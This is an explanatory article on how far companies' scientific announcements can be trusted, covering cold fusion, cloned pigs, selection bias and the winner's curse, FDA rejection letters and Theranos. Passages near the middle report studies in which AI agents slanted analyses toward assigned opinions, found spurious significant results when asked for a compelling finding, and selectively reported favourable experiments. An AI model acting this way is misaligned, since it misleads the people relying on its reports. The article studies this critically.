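# How well scientific breakthroughs announced by companies have held up

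## Company announcements, journal papers and what it means for a claim to hold up

A company announcement is a scientific claim that a company makes public through its own channels, such as a press release, blog post or launch event, with or without a paper in a scientific journal. Biotechnology firms have announced cloned animals and new vaccines this way, and computer firms have announced quantum computers faster than ordinary ones. AI firms now announce new materials, mathematical proofs and the abilities of their own models.

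Readers usually have to decide how much of a company's announcement to believe on the day it is made, without the data. Earlier announcements are some help, because other people have since checked many of them and we know the results. But whether a claim held up depends on what counts as checking, and the familiar advice to trust journals and distrust press releases works less well than one might expect.

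### How a result reaches the public

Companies can announce a scientific result by at least six routes, which differ in who has looked at it beforehand and how much material outsiders get to check it with.

| Route | Outside assessment before the public hears | What an outsider can work from |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | None | A page or two of prose, often with no data |
| Blog post | None | Charts and examples of the company's choosing |
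| Technical report | None, though it may look like a journal paper | As much method and data as the company cares to give |
| Preprint (a paper posted publicly before peer review) | At most a basic screening | A full paper |
| Journal paper | An editor and a few specialist referees | A full paper, sometimes with data and code |
| Journal paper with a company publicity campaign | Referees for the paper, nobody for the campaign | The paper, plus claims that may go well beyond it |

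In peer review, other specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it. These referees check whether the method could answer the question, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether somebody has done the same thing before. They can also demand another control experiment. Passing peer review means that a few specialists found the paper sound as written. Referees rarely repeat an experiment or work through the raw data, and they have no way of knowing about runs left out of the paper.

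Sometimes referees lack the decisive evidence because nobody has it yet. This happened with BICEP2, a telescope in Antarctica, in a case that involved no company. In March 2014 the BICEP2 team told the press at Harvard that it had detected traces of gravitational waves from the early universe, and *Physical Review Letters* published the refereed paper in June. An astrophysicist explained in The Conversation that the team had to subtract the glow of dust in our own galaxy and, without detailed maps of that dust, had relied on models. Maps from the Planck satellite then cast doubt on the detection.

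### Press conferences and the Ingelfinger rule

Complaints about scientists who go to the press first are old, and companies were among the earliest targets. In 1980 Spyros Andreopoulos, a public affairs officer at Stanford's medical school, wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about "gene cloning by press conference", with young biotechnology firms such as Biogen and Genentech in mind. "Science by press conference" has been a term of abuse ever since.

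By then the same journal already had a policy against the practice. In 1969 its editor, Franz Ingelfinger, announced that it would consider only articles contributed solely to it. Other medical journals copied the policy, which became known as the Ingelfinger rule. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *Ingelfinger rule*, the policy is why many researchers are reluctant to discuss a study in detail before publication. In *More on the Ingelfinger rule*, a later editor, Relman (1988), distinguished the rule, which restricts scientists, from the news embargo, an agreement with reporters about when they may run stories on a forthcoming article.

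Neither was popular with the press. According to Altman (1996), in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*, critics thought the rule restricted the flow of information, while supporters answered that findings released before review might be wrong. The journal made exceptions, for instance for results that researchers presented at scientific meetings, but not for preprints. Resnik, in *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, writes that its editors decided in 1995 that posting a paper on a preprint server would disqualify it from publication, partly because they feared that patients would misread unreviewed work and stop taking their medicines. Many journals have since relaxed their policies.

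The rule's only penalty is refusal to publish. This deters an academic whose career depends on papers, but a company that mainly wants to reach investors or customers has much less to lose.

### Cold fusion, 1989

Cold fusion is the standard example of science by press conference, but it fits imperfectly because the scientists worked at universities and had a paper on the way. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy and normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah announced that two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, had achieved it at room temperature. The university promised a "virtually inexhaustible source of energy", and said that the work would be published in May and that it had filed for patents.

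The chemists Fleischmann and Pons ran a current through heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium replaces the ordinary kind. The deuterium packed into a palladium electrode, and they measured the heat that came off. *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989) reported that the heat could exceed 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours, which the chemists thought no chemical reaction could explain.

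The heat the chemists reported was far too large for the number of fusion reactions they inferred. The known fusion reactions between deuterium nuclei also give off neutrons and tritium, and from their measurements the chemists inferred about ten thousand such reactions a second. Producing the heat would have required between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion a second. They admitted the gap in the paper, attributed it to a "hitherto unknown nuclear process", and conceded that the results raised more questions than they answered. The university's release described the neutrons and tritium only as expected by-products of fusion and did not mention the gap.

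The journal received the manuscript on 13 March and the revised version on 22 March, the day before the press conference, so peer review took place within nine days. The authors later published fifteen corrections. These added an omitted co-author, Marvin Hawkins, changed the top of the vertical axis on the graph offered as evidence of neutrons from 25,000 counts to 1,000, and reduced one projected energy yield from 1,224% of break-even to 308%. A referee could perhaps have caught some of these errors by reading the manuscript, but somebody had to build the cell to find out whether the heat was real.

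Scores of groups tried to reproduce cold fusion, and by June, Physics Today reported that negative results were outnumbering positive ones. The US Department of Energy convened a panel of 25, whose members visited six laboratories over six months. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) summarises the panel's findings: 13 of 18 experiments showed no excess heat, and the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. When the department looked again in 2004, most reviewers were still unconvinced, though one thought the case proven. Google funded the most recent large attempt, a programme with several universities intended to give the idea a fair second hearing. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect.

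### PPL Therapeutics, 2002

The second case was the opposite. On 2 January 2002, PPL Therapeutics, a small Scottish company famous for its part in cloning Dolly the sheep, announced five cloned piglets, born on Christmas Day. It had disabled a gene in them that makes the human immune system destroy pig organs within minutes of a transplant. The company's shares rose 44%, according to Naik (2002) in *Companies Bypass Peer Review to Grab Headlines*, or 46%, based on the prices in Foley (2002), *These PPL little piggies pleased the market*, which reported a rise of 24.5p, to 77.5p.

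Two days later *Science* published a similar result from Immerge BioTherapeutics, a company near Boston, and the University of Missouri. Reporters had known about that paper but had to respect the embargo, so the American team had to wait while PPL announced first. Immerge's chief executive, Julia Greenstein, found it "really hard to believe" that the timing was a coincidence. PPL said it had not known the paper was imminent. Its research director, Alan Colman, told Naik that a public company has to speak once it holds price-sensitive news, and that in cloning "people don't have time to hang around" for peer review. Immerge's piglets were three months older than PPL's, but the company had waited for other scientists to approve the results. When the piglets' ages became known, in the same week as news that Dolly had arthritis, PPL's shares fell 16% in a morning, according to a Reuters story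 reprinted in GMWatch's *Xenotransplant experts express caution over knockout piglets* (2002).

The pigs were real, though, and the early release did not stop PPL's scientists from publishing them in *Nature Biotechnology* within months. *Targeted disruption of the α1, 3-galactosyltransferase gene in cloned pigs* (2002) confirmed the altered gene in all five piglets. It also reported two facts missing from PPL Therapeutics' *World's First Announcement Of Cloned 'Knock-Out' Pigs*. There had been six piglets, of which five were of normal weight and apparently healthy, and the team had disabled only one of the two copies of the gene that every pig carries. Immerge had also disabled only one copy, as Science News' *Cloning's ups and downs* pointed out, and still had to breed animals with neither copy working.

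PPL had also announced a result by press release a year earlier, and that claim fared worse. The company said it had returned skin cells from an adult cow to their embryonic state, but declined to give details. Its shares rose 11% that day. By January 2002 no paper had followed, and the company was backing away from the claim. "It's embarrassing," Colman told Naik. "We've had trouble keeping the cells alive."

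### Three questions in place of one

Both groups in the pig story were companies. Immerge was a joint venture between the drug maker Novartis and a listed biotechnology firm, but unlike PPL it waited for referees before announcing its result. The cold fusion work was refereed, and no company was involved. The phrase "company or journal" mixes up three questions: who did the work, who checked it, and when the public heard. The answers can combine in almost any way.

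Even the term "peer-reviewed" covers a wide range of standards. In November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, said it had cloned a human embryo and published the work in a peer-reviewed paper in *e-biomed*, a two-year-old online journal. The paper made front pages around the world. Critics then pointed out that the embryo had reached only six cells after five days before dying, and three scientists resigned from the journal's editorial board. Its editor, William Haseltine, replied that knowledgeable people had reviewed the work and that other scientists would have to determine whether it was sound. His reply fairly describes what peer review can promise at any journal.

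Publication, even in a prestigious journal, does not show that a company's claim will hold up. Many of the company claims that specialists have disputed most fiercely appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. *Nature* published Google's 2019 claim that its quantum computer had outperformed classical supercomputers, and Google DeepMind's AI-predicted crystals in 2023. Microsoft's search for an exotic state of matter on which to build a quantum computer has also led to *Nature* papers, some written with university physicists in Delft.

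### Four outcomes

A claim holds up if later checks confirm it as stated. It is narrowed if only a weaker form proves true, and overturned if others show it to be false or the people who made it withdraw it. It is unresolved if specialists still disagree. Independent checks, by people who neither made the claim nor gain from it, count most. A claim that no outsider has tested does not count as having held up, however old it is.

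These verdicts apply to individual claims, since one announcement usually contains several. PPL's paper claimed only that five healthy piglets carried one disabled copy of a gene, and that held up. The release went further. Its title claimed the world's first announcement of such pigs, which may well be true, but Immerge had the first pigs. The company also predicted clinical trials "in as little as four years", starting with insulin-producing cells, and told Foley that organ transplants would begin around the end of the decade.

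The line of pigs did lead to transplants, but much later. PPL became Revivicor, which United Therapeutics bought in 2011. *Genetically Modified Animal-Derived Products* recounts that US regulators approved Revivicor's pigs for food and medical products in 2020, and that surgeons put a heart from one of the company's pigs into a living patient in 2022. The paper held up, but the claims in the release were narrowed. A company can cite a sound paper for years to defend a forecast that no referee reviewed, which makes the difference between the two easy to miss.

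Both versions of the cold fusion claim were overturned, though a few researchers still pursue the idea. The cow cell claim, which PPL itself gave up on, also counts as overturned.

### Two reasonable places to start

People come to company science with one of two expectations, and there is something to be said for each.

Sceptics of company announcements point first to money. In its pig release, PPL sought a partner to fund the work and estimated the market for organs alone at more than $5 billion. A company in that position gains from attention on the day, whatever happens later, and it doesn't have to announce failed experiments. Russo's *Bypassing Peer Review* quotes Francis Collins, then head of the US genome institute, calling the habit of going straight to the press "regrettable". Collins thought that findings without hard data were becoming more common in genetics because people saw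 more business value in them. Utah showed that, although a university has no share price, one with patents pending has some of the same motives.

The more trusting view starts from what a company stands to lose. Large firms can afford experiments that few universities could, and they employ scientists with their own reputations to protect. Listed companies have legal duties to investors, who can sue if misled. Above all, a company must eventually ship something that works, and customers can judge it more harshly than a journal's referees would. Revivicor's pigs, for example, had to satisfy a regulator, a much stricter test than PPL's press release faced.

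Both arguments have weaknesses. Academics, like companies, often leave failed experiments unpublished. On the other side, Colman said he hadn't waited for review because the company had a duty to tell investors about price-sensitive news, so the law can push companies to announce claims early as well as keep them honest. And having to ship a product may take two decades to expose a bad claim, or may fail to do so for years, as happened at the blood-testing company Theranos.

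Either side could cite PPL as evidence. Within about a year, the company announced in the same way pigs that were real and cow cells that it could not keep alive, and its shares rose on both days. Two cases are not enough to calculate a success rate, which would require knowing everything else the company had tried. Outsiders almost never have that information.

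## How choosing successes from many attempts distorts what is reported

Company announcements usually present successes without describing all the attempts they came from. Reporting only some results, usually the best, creates a selection effect, which can mislead readers even when nobody lies. The size of the effect is often easy to calculate.

### What share of positive results are true

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas for new drugs, of which 10 would work. Each working idea has an 80% chance of passing the test (the test's power), and each useless one has a 5% chance (the false-positive rate). Five per cent is the usual rate because researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

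The test finds 8 of the 10 working ideas. It also passes 5% of the 990 useless ones, or about 50. The company therefore has about 58 positive results, of which 8, or 14%, are true. All 58 have passed the same test, so the company cannot yet tell which 8 they are.

The general formula needs one more quantity, the prior, which is the share of ideas that were right before anyone tested them (here 1%):

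**share of positives that are true = (prior × power) ÷ [(prior × power) + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]**

The formula is older than *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), but that paper made it famous. One of its examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has 60% power, a result that just reaches significance raises the probability that a variant is one of the ten by a factor of 12, but only from 0.01% to 0.12%.

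A second positive test makes a finding much more likely to be true. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the calculation is simpler in odds, because each positive result multiplies the odds by the power divided by the false-positive rate. In the drug example that is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 16 to 99 after one positive test and reach 256 to 99 after two, which is a probability of 72%. About 6.4 of the 8 true positives pass the second test, compared with about 2.5 of the 50 false positives.

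This works only if the second test is independent of the first and the company would have reported a failure. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended the formula to cases where some of several tests are positive. With the numbers above, an idea that passes two tests out of two has a 72% chance of being right. If the company ran ten tests on each idea and at least two came out positive, the chance is only about 10%, yet a press release could report two successful tests in either case.

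Ioannidis's title drew objections. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but thought his argument partly circular because his model allowed even good studies to provide only weak evidence. Ioannidis replied (2007) that the formula accepts any false-positive rate, and that his own estimates of the share of findings that are true ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of study. Stronger evidence does raise that share. If the drug company's test had the same power but passed only 0.1% of useless ideas, 89% of its positives would be true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that other critics find his assumptions about how many hypotheses are true too pessimistic. The dispute is mostly about which numbers to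 put into the formula, and outsiders judging a company's announcement know less about the prior than about the other numbers.

### The winner's curse

Selection also inflates the quantities that companies often announce, such as test scores and percentage improvements. Suppose a company builds ten equally good systems and scores each on a test with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and it is about 2 points for a 600-question test on which a system gets half the answers right. Some systems will score above their true level by luck, and others below it. The highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true level, so if the company reports that score, its figure will be about 3 points too high.

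This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value. The same thing happens when a company enters many versions of a model in a public ranking and reveals only the best. The overestimate grows with the number of tries, as these figures from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show.

| Equally good systems tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
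|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.5 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of tries, and even ten billion tries would give an excess of only about 6.4 standard errors. A small test can therefore inflate the result more than a large pool of tries. Going from 10 tries to 200 does not quite double the excess, whereas cutting the test to a quarter of its questions doubles the standard error and therefore the excess.

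The table assumes that the systems are equally good and that their errors are independent. If all of them answer the same questions, their errors are partly shared and the excess is smaller. The excess also shrinks when one system really is better, because the best system then wins more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction* to their journal paper, calculated the excess for three options. It is 0.85 standard errors when the three are equal, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard error apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

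Part of a winner's lead is usually real. If the true quality of ten systems and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will typically score about 4.4 points above the average and actually be about 2.2 points above it.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in AI systems that improve themselves. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. They also tested the results on 600 separate questions that weren't used for choosing. The final score on the questions used for choosing was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions when there were 16 questions for choosing, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

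Hu and Tang found the same in GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions automatically. When GEPA chose instructions by their scores on 16 questions, those scores showed a gain of 38.8 points at sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. At sorting bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. Halving the apparent gains would roughly correct the first figure but leave the second far too high.

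### Noisy checks and conclusive checks

All of this assumes that the test can be wrong, but some results can be checked conclusively. If a company announces the factors of a very long number, anyone can multiply them to check. A wrong answer cannot pass, so the false-positive rate is zero and the formula gives 100%, however unlikely success was beforehand. Even if the company had failed on 999 other numbers, this factorisation would still be correct. The same goes for a proof that a computer has checked step by step, provided the statement it checked is the one the company announced.

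Selection can mislead readers about how often a method works, even when every reported success is real. Suppose a company announces that its AI system has solved ten open problems, and all ten solutions are right. The system's success rate is about 83% if it tried 12 problems, but only 1% if it tried 1,000. Readers therefore need to know how many problems the system tried. Announcements about the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős raise this question. Even knowing the number of attempts isn't enough if the company chose problems that looked easy.

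When a noisy measurement decides which attempts count as successes, the reported result may be false or exaggerated. A conclusive check ensures that the result is true, but reporting only the successes still makes the method look more reliable than it is.

Many announcements contain both kinds of claim. A genetic test could settle whether PPL's five piglets carried the disabled gene, but not how reliably the company could produce more. Measurements of excess heat in cold fusion cells were noisy, so a reader who heard only about the cells that seemed to produce it could easily have been misled. AI test scores can be confusing because each answer may be indisputably right or wrong, while the average over a few hundred questions still includes a good deal of luck.

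### Results that go missing

Selection often happens before anybody drafts a press release. Positive results are published more often than negative ones, a tendency called publication bias. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites Franco and colleagues' study of social-science experiments, in which strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published. AI research also has a shortage of published negative results, which *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes to rejections, the time it takes to write them up and the few citations they receive.

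Chauhan worries that AI systems that read the literature and propose experiments will inherit its bias toward positive findings and add to it. In his model, searching for papers, summarising them and judging the results each increase the bias slightly, and together they multiply it by 2.18. Some increase is plausible, but the 2.18 figure comes from three rounded assumptions, and nobody has measured it in a working system.

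A company can also pick successes from within one study. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company that checks its results after each fifth of the patients, and stops as soon as they are significant, also raises its false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%. Readers cannot detect either practice if the company reports only the outcome that worked or only the final number of patients.

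Ioannidis included such practices in his formula as bias, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If that share is 10%, the 1,000 drug ideas yield about 152 positives, of which about 8 are true, and the proportion of positives that are true falls from 14% to 5%. He expected more bias where money was at stake, and where methods were still unsettled and people reported only their best results. In 2005, he gave artificial intelligence as an example of an unsettled field.

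AI agents have since made this kind of searching very cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing opinions, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and had them analyse the same data. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned opinions. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, and an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment with newer models in *Inference After Coding Agents* and found that the assigned opinions no longer made any difference.

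The newer models still selected results. Gunsilius and his co-authors simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Four leading agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. When analyses written by one of these agents were run on fresh data with no effect in it, they came out significant only about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Each analysis was therefore sound, and the excess of significant results came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

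Selection can occur even at the last step, when someone interprets the results. In an experiment in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to look for results that supported a hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates, but it changed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis.

### Registration, fresh data and the denominator

Researchers can register a study before it starts by publicly filing its hypothesis, main outcome and stopping point. Outsiders can then notice if a result is missing or the main outcome has changed, although registration does not force anyone to publish a failure. Registration suits drug trials, which are few and expensive, better than it suits AI development, where a team may try hundreds of variants and has little reason to file a plan for each.

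Testing on fresh data is easier to arrange. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. This works only if nobody has used those questions to choose between versions.

When fresh data are not available, statisticians can correct the best result for the way it was selected. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a way to calculate valid margins of error for the best of several candidates, since the usual margins ignore how the candidate was chosen. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an AI agent on parts of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis when the result looks worse. This reduced false positives in their simulated trials to about 5%, but the corrected test detected a modest real effect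 only half the time, compared with 79% for a test specified in advance.

The third remedy is to report how many attempts were made. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of automated trading strategies, kept a record of everything its researchers tried, which came to 545 trials by the time they evaluated their main strategies. They calculated how well the best of 545 worthless strategies would do by luck, using much the same reasoning as in the table above, and required their own strategies to beat that figure instead of zero. None of their strategies came close. Most financial press releases would have reported only the best strategy and its returns.

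The number of attempts a company reports depends on what it counts as an attempt. It can count its final runs and leave out the pilot runs, or count each problem once however many times its system attempted it. Logs help reveal this kind of selective reporting. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two systems for automated AI research favoured experiments with good scores on the final test data when deciding what to report. An automated auditor that read only the finished papers was right about such faults 51% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

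Reports of failed experiments are also useful to anyone who might otherwise repeat them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be rational, because finding a record of a failed experiment took more effort than running it again. Language models now make such records easy to search. Companies may still withhold their failures, because publishing them would help competitors avoid the same mistakes.

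### Searching a large pool on purpose

Scientists can fairly reply to much of this that many discoveries come from searching a large pool. Chemists screen thousands of compounds because they cannot predict which one will work, and the failure of the others doesn't count against the drug they find.

In the drug example, 1 in 100 of the 1,000 ideas is right. The first test narrows them to 58, of which 1 in 7 is right. The company's mistake would be to announce these 58 without testing them further. If it runs a second test on the 58 and a third on the 9 or so that pass, about 98% of the ideas that remain are right. This takes fewer than 1,100 tests in all, and the main drawback is that the tests reject about half of the ten ideas that are right.

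A search through many outcomes can also find real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave some of the simulated employment trials a real effect, the agent chose an outcome that the programme had changed in 87 of 99 datasets when the effect was modest, and in 98 of 99 when it was larger. The same kind of search had produced false findings in datasets with no effect. An outsider who sees one significant result cannot tell which kind of dataset it came from, so someone has to repeat the chosen analysis on data that were not used in the search. Proofs and factors can be checked conclusively as soon as they are found, so large searches for them are much safer to report than large searches for drug effects.

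Picking the top scorer is often sensible, even though the estimate of its value can be too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that compare several treatments, where someone who only has to choose one needs to know which is best but not exactly how good it is. A company choosing which of its ten systems to sell is in that position, but a customer deciding whether the system is worth the price needs an accurate estimate of its value.

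## Company statements compared with regulators' files and publication records

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give its data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including results it would rather not announce. If the FDA decides against approval, it explains why in a complete response letter. For decades the agency kept these letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, so the public usually learned the reasons for a rejection only from the company. Comparing the letters with the companies' press releases makes it possible to count what the companies left out.

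### Sixty-one rejection letters

FDA staff could read both the agency's rejection letters and the companies' press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 rejection letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 with the companies' press releases. They split each letter into separate statements, one for each problem with the application. If the FDA thought a drug unsafe, ineffective and poorly manufactured, its letter would yield three statements (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

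The letters contained 687 statements, or about 11 each. The researchers looked for press releases on company websites, through search engines and in the database where listed companies file reports for investors. They counted a statement as matched if anything in the release covered the same issue. This standard was lenient because a company could meet it without saying how serious the problem was.

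Companies issued no release about 11 of the 61 letters (18%). For another 13 letters (21%), the release contained nothing that matched, so 26% of the 50 releases issued had no match. The median release matched just one statement, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

| What the FDA told companies | Number | Mentioned in a press release |
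|---|---|---|
| Problems of any kind | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Problems with efficacy (whether the drug works) | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Problems with safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| All other problems | 346 statements | 41 (12%) |
| A new trial is needed for safety or efficacy | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| More deaths among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

Companies left out most problems of every kind, so they do not seem to have singled out safety and efficacy problems to hide. They were much more willing to mention that the FDA wanted a new trial. Clinical Research News suggested that this makes a rejection look slightly better, since the company can say it knows what to do next. The last figure in the table is the most troubling, although it covers only seven drugs. In its letters about these drugs, the FDA reported higher mortality among patients who took them,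 and only one company mentioned this in its release.

The 14% is the share of the FDA's statements that appeared in a company's release. Gaffney misread it as the share of the companies' statements that matched the FDA's. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that what companies did say was "typically accurate", though incomplete. When the FDA cited the study ten years later, it said that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. Leaving out a higher death rate can certainly mislead people, but the researchers measured omissions, and they also counted problems as omitted when a company had issued no release.

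Two industry lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the researchers had not assessed which of the FDA's reasons were important, or whether each rejection mattered enough to investors that the company needed to announce it. They also pointed out that the researchers worked for the FDA, which had wanted to publish the letters since 2010. They thought the FDA was frustrated at having to keep quiet while companies called its decisions arbitrary.

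The 14% figure is considerably weaker evidence because it doesn't account for how important each problem was. A company that described the two most serious of 11 problems would have given investors a fair account and still scored only 18%. But this does little to excuse leaving out deaths. The FDA had no money at stake in these drugs, but it did have a policy to promote. The effect of the researchers' interest in the result is harder to assess, because nobody outside the FDA could read the letters and repeat the count.

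The study also covers only rejected applications, so every company in it had bad news to report. It cannot show how often companies' breakthrough announcements are false, or how often promising drugs, including those discovered with AI, succeed in trials.

### Refused applications and announced results

Four FDA researchers, two of whom had worked on the first study, later made a similar comparison at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application because too much is missing. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found 103 such refusals among 2,475 applications submitted between 2008 and 2017. Companies disclosed only 16 of the refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, even though the researchers counted partial mentions. By contrast, earlier research they cite found that companies announce 88%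 of their applications for new drugs.

Listed companies disclosed 14 of the 42 refusals they received. Private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This supports the view that legal duties to investors make companies more open, although listed companies did not disclose two-thirds of their refusals. Small companies disclosed a larger proportion of their refusals than big ones, perhaps because one refusal matters more to their share price, but chance could explain that difference.

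The best comparison for good news is an older study, *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research*, which examined 235 press releases about research results that ten large drug companies issued in 2005. Only 20% described a study in a peer-reviewed journal, while 59% reported results from scientific meetings and 21% gave no source for the data. Most releases stated the size of the study (81%) and mentioned harms (76%), but only 13 of the 235 mentioned a limitation. These figures don't show whether the results later held up.

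### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025 the FDA began to publish its rejection letters in one place. The first batch of more than 200 concerned products it had since approved, and many of the letters were already public in its files, as the law firm Debevoise noted in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2026). The bigger change came that September, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. It leaves in the names of the company and the product but blacks out trade secrets, so outsiders can usually read more about a drug's clinical trials than about its manufacture.

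Patients have a direct interest in these letters. Barbara Mintzes, who wrote an editorial on the 2015 study, told The Rheumatologist that the letters matter most when a company has sought a new use for a drug already on the market.

The legal objections concern the FDA's authority and the way it made the change. Dickos and Butler (2026) wrote in *CRL Release Update* that the agency had long treated such letters as exempt from disclosure and reversed this without inviting public comment. On 20 April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing them. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*, the company called publication "unlawful" and wanted the FDA at least to warn companies beforehand and give them ten days to object. RAPS reported that Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argued at a conference in June that the policy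 broke the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions.

Companies also object on commercial grounds. Karst and Torrente argued in 2015 that competitors would use the letters to gain an advantage. When the FDA first proposed publishing them, in 2010, the eye-care company Bausch + Lomb warned that they could reveal how it designed its trials. The drug maker GSK supported the idea, provided the FDA kept protecting information whose release could seriously harm a company's competitive position.

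The FDA stopped publishing letters in April 2026, after the petition, but did not confirm this until July. Days later, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), it posted 14 more and a spokesperson said publication would continue. The government also planned to propose a rule in October to give the policy a firmer legal basis, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026), and the FDA had asked Congress for explicit authority. By 12 November publication appeared to have stopped again, as Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

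### Whether companies now disclose more

Analysts think companies have become more open about rejections, but nobody seems to have measured it. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, described this as a personal impression and had not seen a formal quantitative analysis. Baral recalled a company that, before the change, kept telling investors it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. When Baral obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, the FDA's position turned out to have been clear and consistent.

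Disc Medicine is the best example of the new openness. It published its rejection letter with its announcement in February 2026, and its chief executive, John Quisel, told investors that the company was proud to be part of a new standard. But the company could already expect the FDA to publish the letter anyway.

There is good reason to expect some improvement, because investors who can read the FDA's letter can sue a company whose press release left out its most serious criticisms. Debevoise advised companies to write every statement on the assumption that the letter will become public. Companies might respond by giving more detail, or by saying less and choosing their words more carefully.

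Researchers could test whether prompt publication changes what companies disclose by repeating the 2015 comparison on press releases from before September 2025, from the months when the FDA was publishing letters promptly, and from the periods when it paused. Blacked-out passages in the letters would make manufacturing problems hard to count, and a few months might not provide enough rejections. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA will write the letters differently now that it knows the public will read them. If it started listing fewer minor problems, companies would appear to disclose a larger share of the problems without having changed their behaviour.

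### Theranos and "stealth research"

Regulators hold files like these only for products that need their approval. For other claims, outsiders must rely on what a company has published, which is often very little. The best-known example is Theranos, a start-up that said its machine could test for hundreds of diseases from a few drops of fingertip blood. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2014, according to Salon's *Why "stealth research" is the bane of scientific inquiry* (2022).

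*Stealth research* (John Ioannidis, 2015) listed seven newspapers, magazines and websites that had covered Theranos. Ioannidis then searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found only two papers by Theranos employees, neither of them about the company's technology. He called this way of working "stealth research".

Months later *The Wall Street Journal* accused Theranos of fraud. The company had raised more than $700 million by the time it dissolved in 2018, according to HealthExec. Its claims about the machine were false, so they count as overturned. Ioannidis had noticed that nobody outside the company could tell whether the blood tests worked. He had not shown that they failed, and a search of PubMed could not have shown it.

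### Counting papers at highly valued start-ups

Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan then studied how common this was. In a 2019 paper in the *European Journal of Clinical Investigation*, they counted publications by 47 health-care "unicorns" (start-ups valued at more than $1 billion). Of these, 18 were still private and 29 had gone public or been sold.

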